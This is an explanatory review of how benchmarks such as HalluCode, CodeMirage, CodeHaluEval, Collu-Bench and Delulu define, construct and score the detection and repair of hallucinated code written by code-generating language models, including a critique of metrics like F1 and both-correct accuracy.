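# How well code-generating models detect and correct hallucinated code: benchmarks, metrics and results

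## What hallucinated code is and what the benchmarks ask

Code-generating language models write computer programs from instructions in ordinary language. They build a program by repeatedly predicting the next token (a short piece of text), having learned to do this from large amounts of text and source code. Millions of developers use these models through assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Some of the resulting code looks plausible but relies on something that does not exist, or departs from what the user asked for. Researchers call this hallucinated code, a term borrowed from research on chatbots that invent facts. Since 2024, several groups have published benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) to test whether models can recognise such code, identify what is wrong with it, locate the fault and repair it.

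Most programs lean on libraries, collections of ready-made code that other people have published. One of them, pandas, lets programs in the language Python work with tables. Suppose a user has a table called `df` and wants to drop the rows with missing values. Here are two lines that a model might write:

```python
df.remove_nulls()   # invented
df.dropna()         # real
```

The first line comes from *Delulu* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which a model fills gaps in existing files. It reads naturally, and a reviewer who does not know the library by heart will probably approve it. But pandas has no method (a command that belongs to a kind of object) of that name, so Python stops at this line with an AttributeError. The documented method for removing missing values is `dropna`. To catch the error, a reviewer has to know the library, look up the method, or run the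 code.

### Unit tests and pass@1

The usual way to judge code is to run it. A unit test runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. For example, a test for a function that removes incomplete rows might give it a three-row table with one gap and check that two rows come back. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python problems. Each problem gives the model a function's name and inputs and a description of what the function should do, but not the tests. A solution counts as correct only if it passes all the tests.

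The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves with a single attempt. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so one attempt per problem is a noisy measure. The 2021 paper therefore drew n = 200 samples for each problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k samples, picked at random from the n, all fail. For k = 1, the expression simplifies to c/n, so a model with 50 passing samples out of 200 scores 0.25 on that problem. Other studies, such as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), take one sample per problem, with the model always choosing the most likely token.

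Tests can catch errors only in the behavior they exercise. HumanEval+, which extends HumanEval, adds about 764 tests to each problem because the original tests let too many wrong solutions through. Even with better tests, a failure shows that the code is wrong but not whether the model invented a method or made a counting error. Whether that difference matters depends on how hallucination is defined, and benchmark builders disagree on the definition.

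### Three definitions

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines hallucination broadly, as a conflict between the code and the user's request, the surrounding code, or common knowledge. The first version of the paper, which came with the benchmark HalluCode, has five categories: conflict with the user's intent, inconsistency with the code's context, repetition, dead code (statements whose results the program never uses), and conflict with knowledge about libraries and variable names. In its example of repetition, CodeGen, an early code model, tries to find the largest prime factor of a number by testing for 2, then 3, then 5, in near-identical lines. Invented library features, which most people would picture as hallucinated code, are only part of the last category, which made up 15.1 per cent of the hallucinations the researchers found.

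A later version of the paper regroups hallucinations into three categories with twelve types and defines them more precisely. Only direct and obvious conflicts count, which excludes syntax errors (breaches of the programming language's grammar), unfinished solutions and faults that show up only after some reasoning. Code can therefore be broken without containing a hallucination, while working code can count as hallucinated if it has dead statements. In the first version, Liu and colleagues attributed nearly a fifth of the faulty programs to causes other than hallucination.

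Tian, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *CodeHalu*, let execution decide. They call code hallucinated if it looks correct but does not run as expected or does not meet the requirements. To find the types they ran the output of 17 models on programming problems and collected the failures that kept coming back, which gave four types with two subtypes each:

- Mapping hallucinations mishandle data: the code performs an operation that the type of data does not allow, or asks for an entry that a list or dictionary does not have.
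- Naming hallucinations refer to variables, properties or modules that do not exist or that the program cannot load.
- Resource hallucinations exhaust the memory or another physical limit, or run into numerical overflow or badly controlled loops.
- Logic hallucinations run and give the wrong result, or trail off into incoherent output.

A machine can apply this definition, but it makes nearly every failing program a hallucination. In *CodeTD*, Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) count any code that does not solve the given problem as a hallucination, and they note that this almost coincides with Tian and colleagues' definition. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also counts code with invalid syntax. This adds few cases, since Tian and colleagues found an average syntax-error rate of only 0.002 in 105,958 samples from 16 models. Logical errors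 are much more common. Voronkova and colleagues, who worked with models such as CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, report that they make up about 78 per cent of incorrect code, so treating them as ordinary bugs would exclude most of the hallucinations in that study.

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) reserves the word "hallucination" for ungrounded code, which brings in an entity, a property or a claim that does not exist or cannot hold. A code error is a defect in a program whose libraries and algorithms are real. The paper's proposed test for telling them apart is whether a perfect debugger could fix the program without replacing the things it relies on. A quicksort (a standard sorting procedure) with a wrong boundary is a code error, because the debugger only has to correct one condition. A program that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination, because no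 such module exists and the debugger would have to substitute something else.

Dasu and colleagues acknowledge that the test leaves a grey area when a model chooses a real function that is wrong for the purpose. They treat this as an error if the function could meet the request under some reading, and as a hallucination if the model claims that the function does something it doesn't. The second half of that rule makes their definition wider than the execution-based one in one respect. A program that runs without errors can still be hallucinated because of a false statement in its comments, which unit tests don't check.

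Two other groups from 2026 stay close to the narrow reading. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) study library hallucinations, which they call imaginary features, meaning code that would work if the functions or arguments it uses existed. Erfanian and colleagues include four kinds of hallucination in their benchmark: invented methods, invented parameters, undefined variables and imports of nonexistent modules. They chose these because each triggers its own error message when the code runs. They deliberately leave out logic faults, and describe the benchmark as a lower bound on how common hallucinations are.

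### The same program under each definition

An example from Liu and colleagues shows how much the verdicts can differ. The task is to list the terms of a number sequence in which each odd-numbered term from the third on is the sum of the two terms before it and the one after it. The program fills its list in order, so at term 3 it tries to read term 4, which it has not computed yet, and Python stops with an error.

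Liu and colleagues do not call this a hallucination, because the code follows the rule as the user stated it and the error is in the reasoning about order. Under Tian and colleagues' definition, it is a mapping hallucination, since the code tries to read a list entry that does not exist. Under the debugger test, it is a code error rather than a hallucination, because the sequence is real, the even-numbered terms have their own simple formula, and a debugger need only compute term 4 first.

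The table compares this program with three others. Liu and colleagues judged the two sequence programs, and the other verdicts come from applying the published definitions.

| What the program does | Liu and colleagues | Tian and colleagues | Dasu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls `df.remove_nulls()` | Hallucination (knowledge) | Hallucination (naming) | Hallucination |
| Reads term 4 before computing it | Reasoning error | Hallucination (mapping) | Code error |
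| Sets term 1 to 1 where the task says 3 | Hallucination (conflict with the request) | Hallucination (logic) | Code error, arguably |
| Works, but computes something it never uses | Hallucination (dead code) | Sound | Sound |

The invented pandas method is the only example everyone would call a hallucination. The third row is marked "arguably" because a debugger could just change the 1 to a 3, yet Dasu and colleagues include a plausible but wrong constant among the hallucinations that tests tend to miss.

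The groups also disagree about how hallucinations relate to errors. Tian and colleagues define errors as faults that stop a program and treat them as a subset of hallucinations. Miranda-Pena and colleagues define errors as any bug that makes code behave incorrectly, and treat hallucinations (imaginary features) as a subset of errors. In Dasu and colleagues' scheme the two categories are mutually exclusive, and in Liu and colleagues' they partly overlap. A statement such as "this model hallucinates in 20 per cent of its programs" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

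### What the surveys make of it

Two 2025 surveys tried to merge the taxonomies and arrived at different results. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by their visible fault: code that does not parse, code that crashes, code that runs but does the wrong thing, and code that works but is wasteful, insecure or hard to maintain. These categories combine nearly all the types that earlier papers had listed, but the support for them is uneven. The survey cites seven papers for wrong behaviour and two for security flaws.

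*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 60 papers and sorts hallucinations by what the code conflicts with: facts about languages and libraries, the user's request, or the environment in which the code has to run. Its definition is fairly narrow, since it requires the code to rely on fabricated, non-existent or unsupported elements. Its taxonomy is wider, because it includes a model writing a bubble sort when the user wanted a merge sort, even though both algorithms exist.

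The surveys disagree on whether syntax errors count as hallucinations. Lee and colleagues include syntax violations in their first category, while Gao and colleagues give the misspelling `pritn("Hello")` as an example of a simple mistake, distinct from a call to a function that the library never had. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) lists other schemes, including a taxonomy by Zhang and colleagues for work on whole projects, which adds conflicts with the rest of the project's code, and CodeMirage, a benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues that sorts by type of defect. Gao and colleagues conclude that the field has no standardised terminology or taxonomy, and nothing published since has supplied one that the others follow.

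### Four tasks, and a different question

A benchmark can test a model on four tasks for a given piece of code, shown here with the pandas line from the beginning. In recognition, the model classifies the code as containing a hallucination or not, and the right answer here is that it does. In type naming, it picks the category, here an invented method. In localisation, it marks where the hallucination begins, here at the word `remove_nulls`. In repair, it corrects the code, most simply by replacing `remove_nulls` with `dropna`.

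HalluCode tests recognition and type naming, and Liu and colleagues tested repair on a separate set of HumanEval solutions, where test cases could confirm the result. Type naming, unlike the other tasks, depends on a taxonomy. The correct label for the pandas line is "knowledge conflicting" in HalluCode and "method" in *Delulu*, so accuracy on one is weak evidence of accuracy on the other. Localisation was a later addition. *CoHalLo* (2025) reports that the earlier datasets it examined label whole programs and do not mark the faulty line. Repair does not strictly require the steps before it, because a model can discard the faulty program and write a new one without finding the fault.

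The papers often call repair "mitigation", but the term can also mean prevention. Liu and colleagues used it in the first version of their paper for fixing existing hallucinated code, and in the later version for prompting a model so that it hallucinates less.

Many hallucination benchmarks measure only how often models hallucinate when writing code, not how well they detect or correct hallucinations. CodeHaluEval, the benchmark that accompanies *CodeHalu*, counts models' failures on 699 programming tasks. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found imaginary features in 8.1 to 40 per cent of responses to tasks that call for libraries, across Claude-3, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemma2 2B, Granite 3B and Qwen3 8B. Of the seven benchmarks in Lee and colleagues' comparison, only CodeMirage and HalluCode have the stated purpose of testing whether a model can detect hallucinations in code it is given.

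A model's performance on one question does not determine its performance on the other. Gao and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 defended wrong answers with further false claims, but could later recognise many of those claims as mistakes. The experiment tested prose rather than code, and the models are now old.

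## How test items with known hallucinations are made

To score a model on recognition or localisation, researchers need programs whose faults they already know. They can insert faults into correct code, which produces injected hallucinations that need no separate labelling because the faults are known from the start. Or they can collect natural hallucinations, which models produced while trying to solve a task. These show the mistakes models actually make, but someone has to find and label each fault. Five benchmarks from 2024 to 2026 show the advantages and disadvantages of each approach.

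### Injecting faults by prompt and rule

In *Exploring and Evaluating Hallucinations in LLM-Powered Code Generation*, the first version of the paper discussed above, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built HalluCode from Code Alpaca, a public collection of 20,022 programming instructions with reference answers. They ran every answer through a Python interpreter and removed 11,552 that failed with anything other than a NameError, assuming they were in another language. They kept answers with NameErrors because some answers use variables that the instruction defines. They used rules of thumb to remove another 2,759 items, some in other languages and some too simple to add a hallucination to. They then removed 48 more by hand, mostly requests to rewrite code that came without any code, which left 5,663 Python tasks.

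A language model wrote Code Alpaca, so some of the supposedly sound reference answers could already be faulty. The researchers read a random sample of 360 and found hallucinations in 16 (4.44 per cent), which they considered acceptable. At that rate, about 250 of the 5,663 answers contain a hallucination. A model that correctly flags one of these loses a point if the test counts that answer as sound.

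Code that calls no library cannot misuse one, so not every fault type fits every program. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to score how well each of their five fault types suits a task, using seven simple features such as code length and similarity to the prompt. They trained it on real model outputs that they had labelled by hand. If the outputs for a problem contained N hallucinations of some type, the target score for that type was 1 − 1/(5N), so one hallucination gives 0.8 and two give 0.9. If there were none, the target was 0.2. On held-out problems, the network ranked exactly the right types highest in 57.30 per cent of cases, compared with at most 36.11 per cent for a greedy strategy.

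The researchers then gave each task one fault type by zero-one programming, a method for finding the best set of yes-or-no choices under fixed constraints. Let $X_{ij}$ be 1 if task i gets type j, and 0 otherwise. The method chooses the values of X that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{5} X_{ij}\,(S_{ij}+R_{ij})$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the network's score and $R_{ij}$ is a bonus that the researchers set by hand. Each type has a quota, and some combinations are off limits. For example, a task with a prompt of 70 tokens or more cannot receive a conflict with the user's intent. Code with an import statement earns a bonus of 5 for a knowledge conflict, while the other types offer a bonus of at most 1, so programs with imports fill the knowledge quota first. The quotas follow the mix of types in the hand-labelled outputs. They produced 1,829 conflicts with intent, 1,810 inconsistencies, 982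 repetitions, 857 knowledge conflicts and 185 pieces of dead code.

For most types, GPT-3.5 then wrote the faulty version, or GPT-4 did where GPT-3.5 performed poorly. The prompt usually contained the task, its correct solution and an instruction to introduce a specific kind of fault, such as a duplicated block or a wrong library call. The model wrote five versions per task. The researchers discarded those whose similarity to the original was an outlier and kept one of the rest at random. Comments in the new code often revealed the fault, so the researchers deleted all comments. For the same reason, they replaced variable names that began with `unused_` or `redundant_`.

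Simple rules produced the remaining items. For wrong variable names, a script replaced one occurrence of a name with the closest lookalike from a pool of 6,858 names. One rule for runaway repetition was to copy the last function more than ten times.

The paper does not describe anyone running or reading the injected code to confirm the fault. Most prompts allowed the model to write code that did not work, but the procedure did not ensure that the code failed. A rewritten condition can be equivalent to the original, in which case sound code is labeled as a hallucination. The prompt for library faults also suggests missing parameters or a poor choice of method, so a "knowledge conflict" may involve only functions that exist. Under the narrow definition of Dasu and colleagues, many such items would probably count as code errors.

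### Asking a model for faulty code

Agarwal, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *CodeMirage*, did without the sound original and had GPT-3.5 write faulty solutions from scratch. They used the 164 HumanEval problems and 973 problems from MBPP, a collection of Python exercises for beginners. For each of these 1,137 problems, they drew one of five fault types at random. The prompt defined the type, gave an example, and told GPT-3.5 to write plausible code with that kind of fault. The requested type became the label. (Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMirage*, present an unrelated benchmark of the same name, for telling whether a model wrote a piece of code.)

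The five types are:

- dead or unreachable code (226 items)
- syntax errors (252)
- logical errors, where the code does not solve the problem (220)
- robustness issues, where the code fails on unusual inputs or does not handle an exception (196)
- security vulnerabilities, including memory leaks (243)

CodeMirage has no category for invented libraries or functions, so a score on it is weak evidence about hallucination in the narrow sense. Hallucination types are also drawn at random, whether or not they suit the problem. A beginner's exercise about adding up a list, for instance, leaves little room for a security vulnerability. Liu and colleagues trained their network because of this difficulty.

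Five people with good knowledge of Python checked a sample of 200 items, with equal numbers of each type. Two labelled each item, choosing from the five types and "no hallucination", and a third settled disagreements. Their average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.76. The majority label matched the requested type for 81 per cent of the items. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the automatic labels are reliable, but about one in five is doubtful, and a model that always agreed with the human majority would score only 81 per cent on this sample.

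One problem is that a program can have several faults, but each item has only one label. The paper's first example is a function that loads a YAML file. Agarwal and colleagues call it a robustness issue because the function does not handle a missing file. The code also opens the file in mode `f`, which Python does not have, so it fails on every file. It also contains a library hallucination, because it refers to `yaml.Baseloader` instead of `yaml.BaseLoader`.

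The faulty programs are also more complicated than the correct ones. For the HumanEval problems, the reference solutions average 2.98 independent paths through the code, compared with 4.42 for the items with dead code. Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence that their method works, but it also means that a detector trained on the dataset can identify some faulty programs by their complexity alone.

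### Collecting models' own failures

Natural failures are common, but it is hard to decide which are hallucinations. To build CodeHaluEval, Tian and colleagues applied their execution-based definition to APPS, a set of demanding programming problems with test cases. Their algorithm recorded how the 17 models' attempts failed, whether with an error, an unexpected result, or output that broke down into repetition or gibberish. It then merged identical outcomes and counted them. A pattern counts as a hallucination if it recurs across several models. The researchers found 18 such patterns, which underlie the four types described earlier.

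The error message alone does not determine the type of hallucination. In one example, a model had to simulate a battle on a grid and wrote one near-identical function after another until it reached its length limit. Python reported a syntax error because the program was incomplete. Tian and colleagues classify the failure as a logic hallucination, since the repetition caused it.

The benchmark includes a problem if a type of failure occurred on it more often than a set threshold. This gave 699 tasks with 8,883 samples: 262 tasks for mapping hallucinations, 173 for logic, 157 for naming and 107 for resources. Average hallucination rates for the 17 models, all from 2024 or earlier, ranged from 33.04 per cent for GPT-4 to 61.53 per cent for Gemma-7B, with GPT-3.5 at 38.98 per cent. The rates would probably be lower on an ordinary mix of problems, because the threshold favours problems that models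 often fail.

The choice of tasks also affects which hallucinations appear. Programming puzzles rarely need unusual libraries, and only 42 of the 699 tasks concern modules that do not exist or that the program cannot load. Ten of the 17 models had a rate of zero on those tasks, although LLaMA-2-7B had a rate of 71.13 per cent. The labels can also miss hallucinations that the unit tests do not trigger. Lee and colleagues point out that some hallucinations show only on particular paths through a program.

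*Collu-Bench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats every program that fails its tests as hallucinated and labels the first token at which it departs from a correct solution. It contains 13,234 failing programs from 11 models (versions of DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and StarCoder2, plus Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini). The tasks from HumanEval and MBPP require the model to write new code, and those from HumanEval-Java, Defects4J and SWE-bench require it to repair a bug.

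Since most problems have many correct solutions, a program can differ from the official one without being wrong. Jiang and colleagues deal with this in four steps:

1. For the three simpler datasets, nine models each write 100 programs per problem, and every program that passes all tests joins the pool of correct solutions.
2. A script renames the variables in all programs to v1, v2 and so on, so that a different choice of names does not count as a difference.
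3. The script compares the failing program with each correct solution and notes the first mismatch.
4. It keeps the latest of these positions, which comes from the correct solution that the program follows for longest.

Suppose a failing program contains `all(x < y for x, y in zip(a, b))` and the closest correct solution has `all(m > n for m, n in zip(a, b))`. Once the variable names are matched, the two lines differ only in the comparison sign, so the label marks `<`.

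Two developers reviewed 100 labels and agreed with 86. Plain text comparison would have matched their judgement in only 57 cases. All 14 disputed labels were wrong because the pool lacked a suitable correct solution. Errors are probably more common for Defects4J and SWE-bench, where running tests is resource-intensive and the pool holds only the project developers' fix and any passing fixes from the models' single attempts. If 14 per cent of the labels are wrong overall, a perfect localiser would score about 86 per cent, far above the roughly one third that trained predictors achieved.

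### Pairs confirmed by running the code

Delulu also injects faults, but into code from real projects, and it runs a test for every item. Erfanian and colleagues took source files from public GitHub repositories and cut a short gap in each. The code they removed is the golden completion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a hallucinated version that changes exactly one element: a method name, a named parameter, a variable or an import. Everything else stays the same, including the formatting, which removes the kind of shortcut that CodeMirage leaves open. In one pair, the golden line is `from PIL import Image, ImageFilter` and the hallucinated line replaces `PIL` with `Pillow`. The mistake is easy to make because users install the library as Pillow but have to import it as PIL.

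Many invented names are easy to spot, so the researchers used four judge models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-Codex and GLM-4.7) to find harder cases. Each judge saw the golden and hallucinated versions separately, explained its reasoning, and accepted or rejected the code. The researchers grouped similar explanations for wrong verdicts and searched their unused code for passages that resembled these cases. Claude Sonnet wrote new faults for those passages, and the judges evaluated the results. The researchers ran three rounds, each with about 10,000 candidates per fault type.

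If the search worked, the judges' both-correct accuracy should have fallen each round. This is the share of pairs in which a judge accepts the golden version and rejects the hallucinated one. Erfanian and colleagues report that the average across judges fell steadily. But a simple average of their published figures, over four judges and four fault types, is 0.56 in the first round, 0.50 in the second and 0.54 in the third. The second round did produce harder items, but the evidence that the third did is weaker.

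The next filter was a difficulty score for each pair x:

$$d(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{4}\mathbf{1}[\text{judge } j \text{ accepts the hallucinated version}]+0.5\sum_{j=1}^{4}\mathbf{1}[\text{judge } j \text{ rejects the golden version}]$$

Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and a pair needs a score of at least 1 to stay. One judge fooled by the hallucinated code is enough to keep a pair, as are two judges who reject the correct code, since each rejection adds 0.5. Rejections get half weight because a judge may reject correct code for reasons unrelated to the hallucination, such as odd variable names. The threshold kept about 58 per cent of the first-round pool.

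Up to this point, every label depended on Claude Sonnet having followed its instructions. The researchers then ran both versions of each file in a Docker container, an isolated environment with the software a program needs. The golden file had to run without errors. The hallucinated file had to fail with the error that matches its type of hallucination: AttributeError for a method, TypeError for a parameter, NameError for a variable and ImportError for an import. An earlier check had discarded files that need other files from their project, which left only about 5 per cent. Roughly 40 per cent of the remaining pairs passed at the first attempt, and about 75 per cent passed after Claude Sonnet had suggested repairs to the environment, such as installing a missing package.

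The error check may be looser than it sounds. In the paper's example of an invented method, Claude Sonnet replaced `route` with `endpoint`, and the resulting error message was for an unexpected keyword argument. That wording belongs to a TypeError, the error for parameters, which suggests that `endpoint` exists but takes different arguments, and so is not an invented method.

Finally, three experienced software engineers reviewed 1,957 pairs. They accepted 1,744 unchanged, edited the hallucinated version in 207 and rejected 6, which left 1,951 samples. All the edited versions passed a second Docker run. The low number of rejections is weaker support for the labels than a blind review would have given, because the reviewers could see which version was supposed to be hallucinated, and people who know the expected answer tend to confirm it. CodeMirage's annotators had to choose the label themselves,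 which is harder.

The finished benchmark covers Python, Java, TypeScript, Go, Rust, C# and C++. Its 1,951 samples come from 950 unique contexts, because the same gap often appears with several hallucinated versions. It therefore has fewer independent tests than samples. Some combinations of language and hallucination type also have few samples. For example, only 22 have an invented parameter in Python, where many functions accept arbitrary named parameters without an error.

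### What each method buys and costs

| Benchmark | Source of the fault | Basis for the label | Published check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluCode | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or a rule | The fault type assigned | 16 of 360 reference answers already hallucinated |
| CodeMirage | GPT-3.5, on request | The fault type requested | Human majority agreed on 81% of 200 items |
| CodeHaluEval | Models trying to solve tasks | Test results and recurrence across models | 16 programmers rated the categories 91.08% reasonable |
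| Collu-Bench | Models trying to solve tasks | Test results and comparison with correct solutions | Developers agreed on 86 of 100 labels |
| Delulu | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A specific error when the code runs | Reviewers rejected 6 of 1,957 pairs |

A program that fails naturally can contain several types of hallucination, but HalluCode's procedure assigns one fault type to each item. Before building HalluCode, Liu and colleagues manually examined 3,084 programs written by CodeGen, CodeRL and GPT-3.5 and found 2,119 hallucinations, often more than one in a program. About a third of the programs with repetition also had a hallucination of another type. It is unclear whether assigning a single type makes the injected items easier. GPT-3.5 named the type correctly more often on HalluCode than on the natural set, but CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder did so less often, and the two sets used different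 underlying tasks.

Delulu also provides some evidence about realism, because it had 11 models fill the gaps themselves. The strongest, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, produced failing code in 15.5 per cent of the contexts, but only 1.0 per cent of its completions were closer to the hallucinated version than to the golden one. When this model failed, it seldom made the mistake that Claude Sonnet had invented. Text similarity is a rough measure, since the two versions may differ by a single word, but the gap is large enough to suggest that plausible injected faults differ from typical ones.

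Delulu has the most reliable labels of the five benchmarks, but its scope is narrower. Because every fault has to raise a predictable error, it omits faulty logic and outdated functions that still work. It also uses only files that run on their own, which excludes invented references to other parts of a project. CodeHaluEval and Collu-Bench include faulty logic, but only because they count ordinary bugs as hallucinations. Gao and colleagues call for unified benchmarks that go beyond general correctness. Pooling these five would not produce one, because a positive label means something different in each.

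Testing a model on items it helped to make can also distort the results. GPT-3.5 wrote most of HalluCode's faults and all of CodeMirage's, and both teams then tested it as a detector. It might detect these faults more easily because they resemble its usual errors, or less easily because it tends to judge such code plausible, and neither study separates the two effects. The same doubt applies to Claude models on Delulu, because Claude Sonnet wrote its faults. Erfanian and colleagues rely on the four judges and the human reviewers to offset the use of a single model to write the faults, but the judges could only select among Sonnet's faults and the reviewers edited about a tenth of them.

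The selection also introduces a bias. A pair stayed in Delulu only if at least one of the four judges got it wrong, and one of those judges, GPT-5.2-Codex, was later tested as a detector. The benchmark therefore contains an unusually large share of the cases that GPT-5.2-Codex misjudged during selection. No Claude model was a judge at that stage, so Delulu does not compare GPT-5.2-Codex and the Claude models on equal terms.

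## How detection and correction are scored

A detection score is a fraction, and its meaning depends heavily on which answers the researchers include in the denominator. HalluCode and Delulu both have a model judge a piece of code, but they count the judgements so differently that a score of 90 per cent on one is not equivalent to 90 per cent on the other.

### HalluCode's four measures

The HalluCode prompt contains a programming problem, an answer to it, and a description of each of the five hallucination types. The model has to reply "No", or "Yes" with the number of a type. Liu and colleagues score the replies with four measures:

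- Valid rate is the share of all items on which the model replies in a usable form.
- Existence accuracy is the share of valid replies that give the right verdict.
- Type accuracy is the share of recognised hallucinations for which the model also names the right type.
- Mitigation accuracy is about repair. It records how often a repair succeeds, and a repair succeeds if the rewritten program passes its tests.

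Existence accuracy and type accuracy each exclude items the model failed at the previous step. Multiplying the first two measures shows the effect of this exclusion. The models are from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Valid rate | Existence accuracy | Right verdicts, as a share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 13.88% | 70.36% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 32.01% | 46.72% | 15.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.57% | 89.84% | 88.6% |

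CodeLlama has a much higher existence accuracy than DeepSeek-Coder. Its accuracy over all 5,663 items is lower than DeepSeek-Coder's, because it gave a usable reply to only about 786 of them, and about 553 of those replies were correct.

The last column counts every unusable reply as wrong, which is fair if the question is whether a developer could rely on the model as an automatic check. If the question is whether the model can recognise hallucinations, the unusable replies are missing data. CodeLlama's accuracy on the full set could then be anywhere from 9.8 per cent (wrong on every item it failed to answer) to 95.9 per cent (right on all of them), which is too wide a range to be much use as an estimate. The range for GPT-3.5 is narrow enough to be usable, at 88.6 to 90.0 per cent.

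The three models also did slightly different tasks. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write a corrected program after each "Yes", but dropped this request for the other two models, which were essentially incapable of repair. GPT-3.5 therefore had longer instructions, but still had by far the highest valid rate.

Type accuracy also requires the model to name the right type of hallucination. GPT-3.5 did so for 51.67 per cent of the hallucinations it had recognised, which is about 45.8 per cent of all items. A model that always answered "Yes" and always named the most common type, conflict with the user's intent, would score 32.3 per cent.

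Mitigation accuracy has a different weakness, since test results don't reliably show whether a program contains hallucinations. In the later version of their study, Liu and colleagues examined 3,120 programs by CodeLlama, two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. They found hallucinations in 1,134 programs, 71 of which had no error. A test-based score would count these 71 as repaired before anyone had changed them. Programs with statements that never run had the highest pass rate of any hallucination type, 57.14 per cent. Another 899 programs had errors but no hallucination, so a program could still fail because of an ordinary bug after a model had removed every hallucination from it.

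### A test without sound code

Existence accuracy also depends on how many items contained no hallucination. Liu and colleagues do not state that number, but their other figures suggest it was zero. If all 5,663 items contained a hallucination, GPT-3.5 recognised 5,015 of them (5,663 × 0.9857 × 0.8984). Multiplying its published accuracy for each hallucination type by the number of items of that type gives a total of 2,591 correctly identified types. That is 51.67 per cent of 5,015, exactly the type accuracy in the paper. The figures would be unlikely to agree so closely if the test had also included many programs without hallucinations.

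If there were no sound programs in the test, a model that always answered "Yes" would have an existence accuracy of 100 per cent, because "Yes" was always the right verdict. GPT-3.5's 89.84 per cent could then come from a model that flags 90 per cent of hallucinated programs and hardly any sound ones, or from one that flags 90 per cent of all programs, sound or not, so that its verdicts carry no information. The prompt may encourage the second behaviour, because it calls the model a "code hallucination recognizer" and describes five kinds of fault before asking for a verdict.

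The researchers made each hallucinated item from a reference answer, so they could also have tested the models on the reference answers as examples of sound code. About 4 per cent of those answers contained hallucinations too, but that is a small error compared with including no sound code at all.

### Precision and recall

Two standard measures separate the two ways in which a detector can be wrong. Let TP (true positives) be the number of hallucinated items that the detector flags, FN (false negatives) the number it lets through, and FP (false positives) the number of sound items it flags by mistake. Then

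$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector catches, and precision is the share of the code it flags that is actually hallucinated. A test with no sound code, such as HalluCode, cannot produce false positives, so precision is always 100 per cent. HalluCode's existence accuracy is therefore recall, calculated only over valid replies.

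Recall also depends on which errors the researchers want the detector to catch. Miranda-Pena and colleagues, who test static analysis tools, compute it once for all errors and once for library hallucinations alone.

Many studies, including *CoHalLo*, combine precision and recall in the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A high F1 requires both high precision and high recall, but a program can get a mediocre F1 without distinguishing faulty code from sound code. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on finding security flaws, gives an example from a test set with 435 vulnerable functions and 435 repaired ones. A program that labels every function as vulnerable has a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, yet it raises a false alarm on every repaired function. Labeling every item as faulty would give the same scores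 on any hallucination benchmark with equal numbers of sound and faulty items.

### Both-correct accuracy

Delulu's pairs allow a stricter score. The judge sees the two versions in each pair separately, and Erfanian and colleagues give it credit only if it accepts the golden version and rejects the other.

A judge that always returns "hallucinated" scores 100 per cent on the hallucinated completions and zero on the golden ones. Its both-correct accuracy is zero because it never gets both members of a pair right. A judge that accepts every completion also has a both-correct accuracy of zero.

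A judge that flags code at random with probability p classifies both versions in a pair correctly with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, when p is 0.5. The same judge's F1 is p/(p + 0.5). Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore raises F1 from 0.50 to 0.64 and lowers both-correct accuracy from 0.25 to 0.09, even though the flags are still random. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) uses the same random baseline for pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. In its tests, F1 was between 0.29 and 0.59 higher than both-correct accuracy, with a median gap of 0.44.

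A judge gives a verdict on both the golden and the hallucinated completion in a pair, so each pair has four possible outcomes. Erfanian and colleagues report the share of pairs with both verdicts right, the share of golden completions accepted and the share of hallucinated completions rejected. The shares for the other three outcomes can be calculated from these figures by subtraction. The table shows the outcomes for the weakest and strongest of the eight judges on the finished benchmark.

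| Verdicts on a pair | GPT-4o-mini | Claude-4.5-Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 52.3% | 92.1% |
| Accepts both versions | 26.8% | 6.1% |
| Rejects both versions | 19.3% | 1.7% |
| Rejects the golden version, accepts the hallucinated one | 1.6% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o-mini almost never flags the sound version of a pair while passing the hallucinated one. In 46 per cent of pairs it gives both versions the same verdict, which suggests that it responds to the surrounding file and overlooks the one element that changed. It would probably do much better if it saw both versions together and had to pick the sound one, but that test would be unrealistic because a reviewer of generated code normally has only one version.

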